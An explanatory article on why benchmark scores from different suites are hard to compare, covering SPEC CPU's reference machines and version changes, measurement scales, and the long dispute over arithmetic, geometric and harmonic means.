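# Why benchmark scores from different suites are hard to compare: base quantities, reference machines and score aggregation

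## How a benchmark score is made

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing computers, programs or AI models. Benchmarks usually come in suites, sets of tests that people run and report together under one set of rules written by the suite's sponsor. Buyers use suites to compare processors, supercomputer centres use them to claim a place in world rankings, and AI companies announce new models with a list of results. Most sponsors combine a suite's results into one number, the score. Within a single suite, a higher score normally means a better result on its tests. Scores from different suites are much harder to compare, because a score of 12 can stand for quite different performance in each suite, and two suites can rank the same machines in opposite orders.

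Both problems arise in the three steps that lead from the test to the score. First, testers directly measure the suite's base quantity, such as seconds of running time, joules of energy, points in a game or correct answers. They then normalize the raw result by comparing it with a reference. For processors, this is usually a reference machine, a particular computer whose running times serve as the standard for all others. Outside hardware, it is a reference level, such as a human player's points or the accuracy of pure guessing. Finally, testers combine the results of all the tests into one score using a formula called the aggregation rule.

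### Two machines and three means

In an example suite of two tests, the reference machine needs 100 seconds for the first and 200 for the second. Machine A finishes them in 50 and 25 seconds, and machine B in 25 and 50. Each machine's ratio for a test is the reference machine's time divided by its own, so a ratio of 2 means it is twice as fast as the reference.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
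| Test 1 (reference: 100 s) | 50 s, ratio 2 | 25 s, ratio 4 |
| Test 2 (reference: 200 s) | 25 s, ratio 8 | 50 s, ratio 4 |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | 5 | 4 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 4 | 4 |
| Harmonic mean of the ratios | 3.2 | 4 |

The arithmetic mean of n numbers is their sum divided by n, which for machine A is (2 + 8) / 2 = 5. The geometric mean is the nth root of their product, here √(2 × 8) = 4. The harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals, here 2 / (1/2 + 1/8) = 3.2. The three means are equal only when all the numbers are equal, as machine B's are. Otherwise the arithmetic mean is the largest and the harmonic mean the smallest, because one very high ratio raises the arithmetic mean a good deal and one low ratio pulls down the harmonic mean.

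From the same runs, machine A therefore scores higher than, the same as or lower than the other machine, depending on which mean is used to combine the ratios. Both machines take 75 seconds to run the whole suite. SPEC CPU, the best-known processor suite, uses the geometric mean of such ratios. Researchers have argued about which mean suits normalized benchmark results since 1986, before SPEC CPU existed.

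Some benchmarks don't use a reference machine or average several results. One is LINPACK, which the TOP500 list uses to rank supercomputers. It has a single test, in which the machine solves a large system of n linear equations. *Evaluatology* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the score as 2n³/3 + 2n² arithmetic operations divided by the running time. With 1,000 equations the count is about 669 million operations, so a computer that finishes in half a second scores about 1.3 billion operations per second.

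Even the first step, marking the answers, involves a choice. Zhan and colleagues list two usual measures for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image-recognition programs. Top-1 accuracy counts an image as correct if the program's first guess is right, while top-5 accuracy counts it as correct if the right label is among the first five guesses. The same output could score 80% on top-1 and 95% on top-5.

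### What arithmetic a scale allows

Whether it makes sense to divide or average a set of numbers depends on what the numbers stand for. The usual starting point is a classification by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A British committee had spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure human sensation, and had ended as divided as it began. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measurement comes in several kinds, and that each kind permits different statistics. He told them apart by asking how one could change all the numbers without losing any information:

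- On a nominal scale the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, and any relabelling will do.
- An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, records order. Any change that keeps the order is harmless.
- On an interval scale equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is a convention. Celsius becomes Fahrenheit by multiplying and then adding a constant.
- A ratio scale has a true zero, and the only harmless change is to multiply by a constant, as in going from inches to feet.

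*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates the principle behind the list, which is to use only statistics that come out the same under every legitimate way of writing the numbers down.

Running times pass the strictest version of this test. Fifty seconds is twice as long as 25 seconds, and the ratio is the same in minutes or milliseconds. Stevens used time to show the difference between the last two scales: one period can be double another, but calling one calendar date double another is meaningless because a calendar's year zero is arbitrary.

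Test scores are more awkward. A count of correct answers is a ratio scale as long as it stands for nothing except answers. Once people read it as a measure of ability, the zero loses its meaning. Suppose an exam has 100 questions with four options each, so that guessing alone earns about 25 marks. One system gets 40 and another 60. Counted from zero, the second is 1.5 times as good; counted from the guessing level, where the marks are 15 and 35, it is 2.3 times as good. The difference is 20 marks either way. (Even that takes for granted that 20 marks are worth as much at the top of the exam as in the middle, which is often doubtful.)

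The type of scale also limits the choice of mean. According to a 1959 table by Stevens, reproduced in *Frequently Asked Questions About Level of Measurement*, the arithmetic mean needs at least an interval scale, while the geometric and harmonic means need a ratio scale. Suppose the two machines' numbers, 2 and 8 for A and 4 and 4 for B, were exam marks with an arbitrary zero, and we moved the zero by adding 10 to each mark. The arithmetic means would go from 5 and 4 to 15 and 14, so A would stay one mark ahead. The harmonic means would go from 3.2 and 4 to 14.4 and 14, so A would overtake B even though the shift added no information.

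Ranks give even less information, since first and second place may be a tenth of a second apart or an hour. But sometimes two sets of numbers can be compared only by their order. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) discusses a benchmark for which people rated the similarity of 353 pairs of words from 0 to 10. The programs being tested often produce similarity values on a different scale, and the dataset came with no instructions for scoring them. Most researchers settled on a rank correlation, which measures only how closely the program's ordering of the pairs matches that of the human raters.

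Statisticians have never fully accepted Stevens's rules. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who apply the four types today leave early criticisms unanswered and ignore decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens was less strict than some of his followers. He conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, and warned only that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Benchmarks need only a modest version of his principle, which is that a ranking reflects the formula more than the systems if moving an arbitrary zero changes the winner.

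### A shared second and a private yardstick

The term "base quantity" comes from metrology, the science of measurement, where its meaning is narrower. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which eight international organisations run together, publishes the field's standard vocabulary. There JCGM (2012) defines base quantities as a set, chosen by convention, in which no member can be expressed through the others. The international system has seven: length, mass, time, electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity. Everything else derives from them, speed from length and time for example. By that standard a running time is a base quantity and an energy reading in joules is not, while points in a video game have no place in the system. For benchmarks the looser sense is more useful: whatever the testers record before anyone processes it. (SPEC also calls some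 of its results "base", after the compiler settings behind them. That usage is unrelated.)

Metrology also explains why times in seconds are much easier to compare across laboratories than benchmark scores. JCGM defines a unit as an agreed quantity with which people compare others of the same kind, expressing the ratio as a number. "Fifty seconds" is therefore already a ratio, fifty times the second, and it is useful because everybody shares the unit. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), on its *SI unit* page on the second, defines it as 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular radiation from the caesium-133 atom, and caesium atoms are alike in every laboratory. To apply the definition, metrologists build measurement standards, such as caesium clocks, which are physical realizations of a quantity with a stated value and uncertainty. Other laboratories link their own clocks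 to these standards through an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations, a property that metrologists call traceability.

Metrologists take great care to keep a unit steady when its definition changes. AIST's *1秒が変わる？* (2026), an article from Japan's national metrology institute, recounts how the second was once based on the Earth's rotation, then from 1960 on its orbit around the Sun, and since 1967 on caesium. Scientists are now preparing another redefinition based on optical clocks. The best of these would drift by about one second in tens of billions of years, compared with one second in roughly 100 million years for caesium. The plan requires the new second to be continuous with the old one, so nobody will notice a change in its length.

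A benchmark score is also a ratio, but its unit is specific to its suite. In the example above, machine A's 8 on the second test means "eight times as fast as this one reference machine on this one program". Dividing seconds by seconds cancels the unit, so the printed result is just 8, which doesn't identify the reference machine or the program. The closest comparison in JCGM's vocabulary is Rockwell hardness, a figure for steel that refers to a test procedure because it has no unit. Engineers include the procedure in the value, as in "43.5 HRC", but people who quote benchmark scores often leave it out. A score of 12 needs the name and version of its suite because, as Welty and colleagues point out, any change to a measurement procedure creates a new instrument.

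SPEC CPU has no rule of continuity between its suites. When its sponsor replaced the 2017 suite with the 2026 one, it changed both the tests and the reference machine. The new reference machine is a Lenovo server with an Arm processor from 2018, which a ServeTheHome reviewer considered an unusual choice. ServeTheHome's unofficial runs gave much lower scores than before, although the processors had not become slower. According to ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite*, there is no official scaling factor for converting old scores into new ones. A single factor would hardly work anyway, because a processor that suits the old programs may not suit the new ones equally well.

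### Who sponsors suites, and what for

No single authority oversees benchmarks the way one oversees units such as the second, so each sponsor chooses base quantities, reference machines and aggregation methods to suit its own purpose. SPEC is a non-profit corporation whose members include the makers of the machines under test. Its run rules for 2026 give the purpose as fair and objective processor benchmarking, with results that others can reproduce and compare. Competing vendors need a measure that none of them can manipulate, which favours running time, a fixed reference machine and long rulebooks. Princeton's PARSEC suite was meant for research on processors with several cores, and a researcher who wants to know why a program runs slowly has little use for one overall number. MLCommons, an industry body, sponsors the MLPerf suites for machine learning hardware. Private testers such as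 Artificial Analysis serve readers who want to choose quickly among dozens of language models, so their main product is a single index.

Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* that academics who build language-model benchmarks want citations and wide use, while companies mainly want to show that their latest product is better. Neither group has much reason to test what a particular customer needs. Their example is Air Canada, whose customer-service chatbot promised a bereavement discount against company policy, which a Canadian court made the airline honour. They think the airline could hardly have foreseen this problem from a good average score on general tests, but a test built from its own policies could have revealed it.

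Zhan and colleagues treat such differences as normal. They call the formula that turns measurements into a verdict a "value function" and expect people with different interests to propose different ones. That seems right, and it means two suites can disagree without anyone having made a mistake.

Some disagreements are also harmless. Machines A and B had arithmetic means of 5 and 4. If the sponsor switches to a reference machine that is twice as fast on both tests, every ratio halves, the scores become 2.5 and 2, and A leads by the same proportion as before. But if the new reference machine still needs 100 seconds for the first test and only 50 for the second, machine A's ratios become 2 and 2, machine B's become 4 and 1, and the means are 2 and 2.5. B is now ahead, though neither machine has changed. When two suites disagree, one therefore has to find out which of the three steps differs,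 and whether the difference changes only the size of the scores or also the order of the systems.

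## SPEC CPU: from seconds to a score

Readers can follow all three steps in SPEC CPU because SPEC publishes the formulas, the reference times and the seconds behind every official score. SPEC (2026) released the current version, SPEC CPU 2026, on 5 May 2026. A committee with members from AMD, Arm, Intel, NVIDIA and other companies looked at more than 70 applications, chose 38 and made 52 benchmarks out of them. Most of the benchmarks come from real software, such as a chess engine, a C compiler, a Python interpreter, a neural machine translator and a model of the Sun's magnetic field.

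CPU 2026 is a package of four suites, each with its own score, and there is no overall score. Two suites contain integer programs, which work mainly with whole numbers and text. The other two contain floating-point programs, which do the decimal arithmetic of scientific simulations. Each kind of program has a SPECspeed suite, which measures how quickly a computer finishes one job, and a SPECrate suite, which measures how much work it gets through when it runs many jobs at once.

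The base quantity in all four suites is elapsed time in seconds. Testers compile the programs from source code and run them with SPEC's tools, which accept a time only if the program's output is correct. The time depends on the processor, the memory and the compiler, so a SPEC score describes the complete system, not just the chip.

### Speed and rate

For SPECspeed, the tester runs one copy of each program. The program may split its work into threads, streams of instructions that different processor cores can carry out at the same time. The result for each program is

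SPECspeed ratio = reference time / measured time

For SPECrate, the tester chooses how many copies to run at once, and each copy uses a single thread. The formula has one more factor:

SPECrate ratio = number of copies × reference time / measured time

SPEC illustrates both formulas with a program that plays the board game Othello. In the SPECspeed example the reference machine takes 37,556 seconds and the tested system 2,956.313 seconds, which gives 37,556 / 2,956.313 = 12.70. In the SPECrate example the reference machine runs one copy in 638 seconds and the tested system runs four copies in 294.95 seconds, which gives 4 × 638 / 294.95 = 8.65.

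These examples only illustrate the arithmetic, because their reference times differ from the published ones. For the Othello program, the reference machine's official results list 1,139 seconds in SPECspeed (SPEC, 2026) and 591 seconds in SPECrate (SPEC, 2026). With those times, the two systems in the examples would score 0.39 and 8.01. The SPECspeed example uses a reference time of 37,556 seconds, which is 33 times the published one. The official run used 32 threads, so the longer time may come from an earlier run on a single thread, but SPEC doesn't explain the difference. The same run of 2,956 seconds scores 12.70 with the example's reference time and 0.39 with the published one.

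The reference machine scores 1.00 in every suite, but it didn't run every suite the same way. It ran SPECspeed with 32 threads, one for each of its cores, and SPECrate with a single copy, which left 31 cores idle. A score of 1 therefore represents the performance of the whole server in SPECspeed but of only one core in SPECrate.

Ampere Computing, which makes the processor, also ran the SPECrate suite on this machine with 32 copies at once. Because the copies shared memory, the chess engine took 1,462 seconds instead of 1,259. SPEC (2026) gives the ratio as 27.6, which is 32 × 1,259 / 1,462. The machine scored 25.3 over the whole integer suite, so the reference machine can score 1.00 on SPECrate with one copy or 25.3 with 32.

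On modern servers the gap between the two kinds of score is enormous. The list of published results from SPEC includes one Dell server, the PowerEdge M7725, with two different pairs of AMD processors:

| Base score | EPYC 9965 (384 cores) | EPYC 9755 (256 cores) |
|---|---|---|
| SPECspeed integer | 8.22 | 8.05 |
| SPECspeed floating point | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| SPECrate integer | 1270 | 1070 |
| SPECrate floating point | 1010 | 991 |

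The scores 8.22 and 1270 measure different things on different scales, so neither describes the 384-core server better than the other. The ranking of the two configurations also depends on the suite. The one with more cores scores 19% higher on integer SPECrate but 4% lower on floating-point SPECspeed.

The reference machine's power readings show another cause of the low integer SPECspeed scores. The machine drew an average of only 84 to 86 watts on four of the thirteen integer programs, about as much as when running a single SPECrate copy, but more than 200 watts on several others. Those four programs can hardly have kept more than one core busy, so a server with 384 cores would gain little from its extra cores when running them.

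### Repeat runs, compiler settings and energy

Running times vary a little from one run to the next, so SPEC requires repeats. The tester can run every program three times, and SPEC's tools use the median time, or only twice, and they use the slower time. In the reference machine's SPECspeed runs, a circuit-design program took 851, 831 and 830 seconds, so the median is 831. If the tester had stopped after two runs, the tools would have used 851 seconds, which is about 2% longer. Some testers may accept that risk to save time, since a full measurement with three runs can be slow. On one system from 2019, the integer SPECspeed suite took almost 25 hours.

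The tester also chooses compiler settings, and SPEC allows two levels of tuning. For a base score, the tester must compile all the programs in a suite with a common set of optimizations. For a peak score, they may choose settings for each program separately. They may also use feedback-directed optimization, which means compiling a program, running it on training data to record which parts of the code are busiest, and compiling it again using that record. Every published result must include the base score, while the peak score is optional. Many vendors report the same number for both, since a valid base result also satisfies the peak rules.

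On the reference machine, peak tuning raised the integer SPECrate score from 1.00 to 1.12 with the same hardware. The Python interpreter improved the most, from 478 seconds to 348, while three of the fourteen programs had identical base and peak times. A comparison of one system's peak score with another's base score therefore partly reflects the effort that went into compiling.

Testers can also measure energy, which gives the package a second base quantity. A power meter records the system's consumption during each run, and the energy score uses the same formulas with kilojoules in place of seconds. One copy of the chess engine used 107 kilojoules on the reference machine, and 32 copies together used 332, so the energy ratio is 32 × 107 / 332 = 10.3. The performance ratio for the same run was 27.6, meaning the machine did 27.6 times as much work per second. The energy ratio is lower because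 the machine also drew about 2.7 times as much power, 227 watts instead of 85.

Energy scores on SPECrate need careful reading for this reason. The reference machine draws 76 watts when it does nothing at all, so most of the energy in the one-copy run goes into keeping the server switched on. Nearly any fully loaded server looks efficient next to that. A Lenovo server with two AMD processors has an integer SPECrate energy score of 81.0, but the reference machine with all its cores in use gets 9.88. The newer server is thus about eight times as efficient as the old one under full load, rather than 81 times. (The run rules from SPEC still name an older Sun server as the reference for energy. This looks like a leftover from CPU 2017, since the Ampere machine has energy scores of 1.00 in all four suites.)

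SPEC lets people publish estimated performance scores if they label them as estimates, and chip designers rely on such estimates years before a product exists. But SPEC forbids estimated energy scores, because chips of the same model differ too much in the power they draw.

### One number from many ratios

The last step is to take the geometric mean of a suite's selected ratios. The integer suites of 2026 have 13 and 14 programs, but the 1992 suite had only six, so the whole calculation fits in a small table. *The SPEC Benchmarks*, a history of the suites with formulas for converting between them, gives these figures for an IBM POWERstation:

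| Program | Reference time (s) | Measured time (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | 2,270 | 115.1 | 19.7 |
| LISP interpreter | 6,210 | 397.1 | 15.6 |
| Truth tables | 1,100 | 38.0 | 28.9 |
| Text compression | 2,770 | 197.9 | 14.0 |
| Spreadsheet | 4,530 | 282.4 | 16.0 |
| C compiler | 5,460 | 413.0 | 13.2 |
| Geometric mean | | | 17.2 |

The arithmetic mean of the six ratios would be 17.9. With the geometric mean, halving any one program's time multiplies the score by the sixth root of 2, an increase of about 12%, whether that program takes 38 seconds or 413.

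SPEC chose the geometric mean partly because of this equal weight. Dixit's *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* reports that the members debated the choice at length and also wanted to keep long-running programs from dominating the result. According to Dixit, there was general agreement that a single number is a poor way to present a suite, but the pressure to provide one was too strong. SPEC urged people to publish all the individual ratios as well.

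### From the VAX to the eMAG

SPEC has changed its reference machine five times since 1989.

| Version | Reference machine | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | DEC VAX-11/780 | 1 |
| 1992 | DEC VAX-11/780 | 1 |
| 1995 | Sun SPARCstation 10/40 | 1 |
| 2000 | Sun Ultra 5/10, 300 MHz | 100 |
| 2006 | Sun Ultra Enterprise 2, 296 MHz | 1 |
| 2017 | Sun Fire V490, 2,100 MHz | 1 |
| 2026 | Lenovo ThinkSystem HR330A with Ampere eMAG 8180 | 1 |

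The VAX was a 1970s minicomputer that many engineers knew well. The first version of SPEC CPU had ten programs and, unlike today's package, an overall score, called the SPECmark. According to Dixit, that score leaned heavily towards floating-point work. Six of the ten programs were floating-point, and vendors used special preprocessors that dramatically sped up two of them. In 1992 SPEC's members voted to stop combining integer and floating-point results, which ended the overall score.

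The biggest jump in the scale came with CPU2000, when SPEC multiplied every ratio by 100. *SPEC Releases New Benchmark Standards* (Bekker, 1999) reported that results would be relative to a Sun workstation, which would score 100. On a result page from SPEC (1999), a slightly faster Sun workstation compressed files in 1,166 seconds, against a reference time of 1,400 seconds. Its ratio for that program is 100 × 1,400 / 1,166 = 120, so it was 1.2 times as fast as the reference. CPU2006 went back to a reference score of 1.

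The Sun Ultra Enterprise 2 has official scores from before and after that change. SPEC (2006) lists its base score on the integer programs of CPU2000 as 116. The same model then became the reference machine for CPU2006, where its published result is 1.00 (SPEC, 2006). Dropping the factor of 100 turns 116 into 1.16. The remaining difference between 1.16 and 1.00 comes from the new programs, the new reference machine and a newer compiler.

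SPECrate's scales have been even stranger. In 1989 SPEC's throughput score looked like its speed score, and people kept comparing the two. *The SPEC Benchmarks* describes how SPEC then gave throughput a different unit, in effect jobs per week in 1992, jobs per day in 1995 and jobs per hour in 2000. In the 1995 version, a DEC AlphaStation that compiled a set of C files in 1,280 seconds got 1.33 for speed and 11.9 for rate, although it ran only one copy each time. SPEC has since returned to the simple formula with the number of copies, so the two kinds of score look alike again and people could again confuse them.

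The Sun Fire V490, the reference machine for CPU 2017, has a published CPU2006 score of 78.8. SPEC warns against dividing CPU2006 scores by 78.8 to convert them to CPU 2017 scores. The 78.8 comes from a run with eight copies on eight cores, whereas the CPU 2017 reference run used one copy on one core. Even matching runs would not give a valid conversion factor.

### Why the reference machine cancels

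Suppose a suite has n programs. The reference machine's times are r₁ to rₙ, system A's are a₁ to aₙ and system B's are b₁ to bₙ. Write G(r) for the geometric mean of the reference times, and G(a) and G(b) for the means of the two systems' times. System A's score is the geometric mean of the ratios r₁/a₁ to rₙ/aₙ. Multiplying these ratios together gives the product of all the reference times divided by the product of all of A's times, and taking the nth root gives

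score of A = G(r) / G(a)

In the same way, B's score is G(r) / G(b). Dividing one score by the other leaves

score of A / score of B = G(b) / G(a)

The reference times cancel out. Each SPECrate score also includes the number of copies run on the tested system, but this number does not depend on the reference machine. SPEC's documentation states that any two systems would keep the same relative performance with a different reference machine. Of the three usual means, only the geometric mean has this property.

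வSwitching to a new reference machine with times s₁ to sₙ on the same programs therefore multiplies every score by the same constant, G(s) / G(r). With the reference machine that needs 100 and 50 seconds, the geometric means of machines A and B both drop from 4 to 2, so the machines stay tied. Under the arithmetic mean, the same change reversed their order.

The Arm processor in CPU 2026's reference machine therefore neither helps nor harms other Arm systems in comparisons with Intel and AMD systems. Any peculiarity of the reference machine affects all scores in the suite by the same factor, so a different reference machine would leave the order of systems unchanged. The choice of programs does affect the order, and the cancellation doesn't correct for a bad choice.

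### When the programs change

The argument above needs both systems to run the same programs. When SPEC replaces the programs, system A has a new set of times, with mean G(a′), and the reference machine has a new mean G(r′). The change in A's score is then

new score / old score = [G(r′) / G(r)] × [G(a) / G(a′)]

The bracket with the reference times is the same for every system, but the bracket with A's own times depends on how fast A runs the new programs compared with the old ones. A single conversion factor would exist only if every system's run times changed by the same proportion.

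In the example, suppose the sponsor keeps the first test and the original reference machine but replaces the second test with a new program. The reference machine runs it in 90 seconds, A in 45 and B in 10. A's ratios are now 2 and 2, and B's are 4 and 9, so their geometric means are 2 and 6. Both machines scored 4 before, so A's score has halved while B's has risen by half, and no single constant converts the old scores to the new ones.

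Real systems differ in this way because their hardware differs. *The SPEC Benchmarks* gives the example of a machine with little main memory but a large cache (fast memory next to the processor). It does well on older suites, whose programs mostly fit into the cache, and relatively badly on newer ones, whose programs don't. A machine with a small cache and plenty of main memory shows the opposite pattern.

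Between the 2017 and 2026 versions, SPEC removed the Perl interpreter, a video encoder and the 3D program Blender, and added programs including a Python interpreter, the SQLite database and an audio compressor. The amount of source code more than doubled, and the memory requirement for SPECspeed rose from 16 to 64 gigabytes. Even programs that appear in both versions have new input data or newer code, so their times are not comparable either.

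SPEC tells users to expect lower scores from the new version because its reference machine, the Ampere eMAG, is faster than the old one, the Sun Fire V490. A given system may be eleven times as fast as the Sun but only six times as fast as the Ampere. SPECspeed scores also drop because the new reference run could use 32 threads, whereas SPEC describes the reference case for CPU 2017 as one copy on one core. Programs that can use many threads are therefore compared with a much faster run than before.

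ServeTheHome measured the drop by running both versions on three small computers: a Dell laptop with an Intel processor, a desktop with an AMD processor and NVIDIA's DGX Spark, which has Arm cores. The scores are unofficial and count only as estimates under SPEC's rules. With one copy of each integer program, the three systems got between 55% and 58% of their 2017 scores. These percentages are nearly equal, and they would be exactly equal if only the reference machine had changed. The floating-point percentages differ more, with the Intel system getting 54% of its 2017 score and the NVIDIA system 46%.

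If the Intel figure were used as a general conversion factor, an NVIDIA system with a floating-point score of 20 in the 2017 version would have a predicted score of 10.8 in the new one. At the measured 46%, it would score 9.2, so the prediction is 17% too high. Equivalently, the NVIDIA system lost about 15% relative to the Intel system only because SPEC changed the programs.

Despite that loss, the NVIDIA system still had the best overall scores for both kinds of program in the one-copy tests, about 10% ahead of the AMD system. With all cores busy, the new scores were more uniformly around half of the old ones. ServeTheHome concluded that the new version had not changed the order of these three systems. Three systems are too few to show how often the order changes elsewhere, and a shift of 15% would be enough to reverse the order of many pairs in SPEC's published list.

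In these tests, the choice between one copy and many mattered more than the choice between SPEC CPU 2017 and 2026. When ServeTheHome ran as many copies as each processor could handle, the AMD system overtook the Intel and NVIDIA systems on both integer and floating-point programs. The AMD processor has 16 fast cores, while the other two combine fast cores with slower, more power-efficient ones, which a one-copy test on the best core doesn't use.

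SPEC's documentation includes graphs of real systems that ran both CPU 2017 and pre-release versions of CPU 2026, with the names and values removed. Systems with higher scores in one version often have higher scores in the other, but SPEC calls the correlation "far from perfect". It therefore offers no conversion formula and considers it invalid to compare CPU 2026 results with anything except other CPU 2026 results. This rules out comparisons with public versions of the same software. For example, timings of the public Stockfish chess engine aren't comparable with results from SPEC's Stockfish benchmark, because SPEC has modified the code to make it portable.

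*The SPEC Benchmarks* takes a less strict view and offers formulas for converting scores between versions up to 2006. It argues that most real machines have a sensible balance of cache and memory, so scores from consecutive versions are closely correlated. The margin of error is large, however. If a formula makes one processor 28 times as fast as another, the paper advises reading this as somewhere between 15 and 60 times. That is precise enough for deciding whether a ten-year-old server is worth keeping, but not for choosing between two new ones that differ by 10%.

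### The retirement of CPU 2017

SPEC retired CPU 2017 on 17 November 2026 and no longer publishes new results for it. Starting three months after the release of CPU 2026, anyone who submitted a 2017 result for publication also had to submit a 2026 result for the same system, so some systems should have official scores on both scales. Licence holders can still publish 2017 results themselves if they follow the rules and state plainly that SPEC has retired the package. They can also still use it internally without the notice.

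The old results remain online, and for many machines they are the only SPEC scores available. A buyer who wants to know how much faster a new server is than one from 2019 may find a CPU 2017 score for the old machine and a CPU 2026 score for the new one. Dividing one by the other gives a meaningless number. A sound comparison requires running the same version on both machines. After the previous version change, SPEC encouraged its licence holders to run CPU 2017 on older computers and publish the results.

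## Which mean? The dispute from 1986 to 2026

Fleming and Wallace opened the dispute in 1986 by arguing for the geometric mean in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*. The journal printed a rebuttal two years later, and both sides have gained supporters since.

### Fleming and Wallace's proof

One of their examples has three processors, X, Y and Z, and two programs. It doesn't give a unit of time, so the times can be read as seconds.

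| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |

Fleming and Wallace objected to the habit of dividing such times by those of a reference machine and then taking the arithmetic mean. With X as the reference, Y needs half as long for Program 1 and twice as long for Program 2, so its mean relative time is (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25. The other combinations work out as follows:

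| Reference machine | Mean for X | Mean for Y | Mean for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Y | 1.25 | 1 | 2.125 |
| Z | 1.25 | 2.125 | 1 |

A lower relative time is better, so each machine appears fastest when it is the reference. SPEC divides the other way round, which gives the same nine numbers. But higher is better with SPEC's ratios, so each machine appears slowest when it is the reference. The geometric mean is 1 in all nine cells because 20 × 40, 10 × 80 and 40 × 20 all equal 800.

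Fleming and Wallace then proved that only the geometric mean meets three conditions. Here f(a, b) is the score that a formula produces from the ratios a and b.

- Reflexive: if both ratios equal a, the score is a.
- Symmetric: f(a, b) = f(b, a), so the order of the programs makes no difference.
- Multiplicative: f(a, b) × f(c, d) = f(ac, bd).

The multiplicative condition keeps scores consistent when the reference machine changes. Multiplying Y's times relative to X by X's times relative to Z gives Y's times relative to Z, and the scores must multiply in the same way. The arithmetic mean violates this condition. Y's times relative to X are 0.5 and 2, and X's times relative to Y are 2 and 0.5. Multiplying them program by program gives 1 and 1, with a mean of 1, but each set of times has a mean of 1.25, and the product of those two means is about 1.56.

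For two ratios the proof takes three steps:

1. By symmetry, f(a, b) × f(a, b) = f(a, b) × f(b, a).
2. By the multiplicative condition, f(a, b) × f(b, a) = f(ab, ab).
3. By the reflexive condition, f(ab, ab) = ab.

The square of the score is therefore ab, so the score is √(ab). For n ratios, we multiply n copies of the score, shifting the ratios by one more place in each copy. The product in every position is then the product of all n ratios, so the score is the nth root of that product.

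The proof is valid, so anyone who rejects the geometric mean has to reject one of the proof's assumptions. Symmetry gives every program the same weight, but dropping it leads only to a weighted geometric mean, which Fleming and Wallace also recommended. A more important assumption, not listed among the three conditions, is that the score depends only on the ratios. A ratio of 2 can mean a saving of one second or one hour, and dividing the times removes that difference.

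### Smith's reply

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, attacked this point. His premise was that one computer is faster than another if it runs the same set of programs in less time. A score in units of time should therefore be proportional to the total time, with each program weighted by its share of the workload, and a score in units of speed should be inversely proportional to that total. Smith conceded that the geometric mean ranks machines in the same order whatever the reference machine, but called it "consistently wrong".

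He showed this with Fleming and Wallace's own three processors, in a version of the example that gives Program 1 a weight of 0.6 and Program 2 a weight of 0.4:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted arithmetic mean of the times | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean of the times | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

For Y, the arithmetic mean is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 38 and the geometric mean is 10^0.6 × 80^0.4 = 23.0. Y is therefore the slowest machine by the arithmetic mean and the fastest by the geometric mean. If a laboratory had six jobs of the first kind and four of the second, X would finish them in 280 seconds and Y in 380. A laboratory that bought Y because of its low geometric mean would wait 36% longer than with X.

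Smith also proposed solving the problem of the changing reference machine by adding up the times first and normalizing afterwards. With X as the reference, Y's weighted time is 38 / 28 = 1.36. With Z as the reference, Y's is 1.19 and X's is 0.875, so Y still takes 1.36 times as long as X. Sums of times are therefore as consistent as geometric means. Fleming and Wallace's proof doesn't contradict this, because it covers only formulas that start from ratios. According to Smith, they also accepted sums and arithmetic means of raw times.

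### The harmonic mean and total time

Engineers often report speeds instead of times, for example in millions of floating-point operations per second (megaflops). In another of Smith's examples, two programs each perform 100 million operations:

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 s, 100 megaflops | 10 s, 10 megaflops | 20 s, 5 megaflops |
| Program 2 | 1,000 s, 0.1 megaflops | 100 s, 1 megaflops | 20 s, 5 megaflops |
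| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | 40 s |
| Arithmetic mean of the speeds | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean of the speeds | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean of the speeds | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 1 takes 25 times as long as Computer 3 but has ten times its arithmetic mean. Only the harmonic means are in the right proportion to the total times. To see why, suppose n programs each perform F operations and take times T₁ to Tₙ. Their speeds are F/T₁ to F/Tₙ, and the reciprocals of the speeds are T₁/F to Tₙ/F. Then

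harmonic mean = n / (T₁/F + … + Tₙ/F) = nF / (T₁ + … + Tₙ)

The overall speed is the total work divided by the total time. For Computer 2, that is 200 million operations in 110 seconds, or 1.8 million operations per second. If the programs differ in size, each program's speed must be weighted by its share of the operations.

Smith also calculated how much the means can differ. If one program always runs at 1 megaflops and another speeds up from 1 to 1,000, the arithmetic mean rises to 500.5 and the geometric mean to 31.6, while the harmonic mean stays below 2. Even an infinitely fast second program would only halve the total time, because the first would still take just as long. This is Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit the overall gain.

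SPEC's ratios aren't speeds in this sense, because the programs don't perform equal amounts of work. In *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance*, Lizy John proved that the harmonic mean of a machine's speedups equals its overall speedup if each program's weight is its share of the total time on the baseline machine. In the two-test suite with reference times of 100 and 200 seconds, machines A and B both took 75 seconds in total, but their unweighted harmonic means were 3.2 and 4. With weights of one third and two thirds, A's mean becomes 1 / (1/3 ÷ 2 + 2/3 ÷ 8) = 4. B's is still 4, and both match the overall speedup, which is the reference machine's 300 seconds divided by 75.

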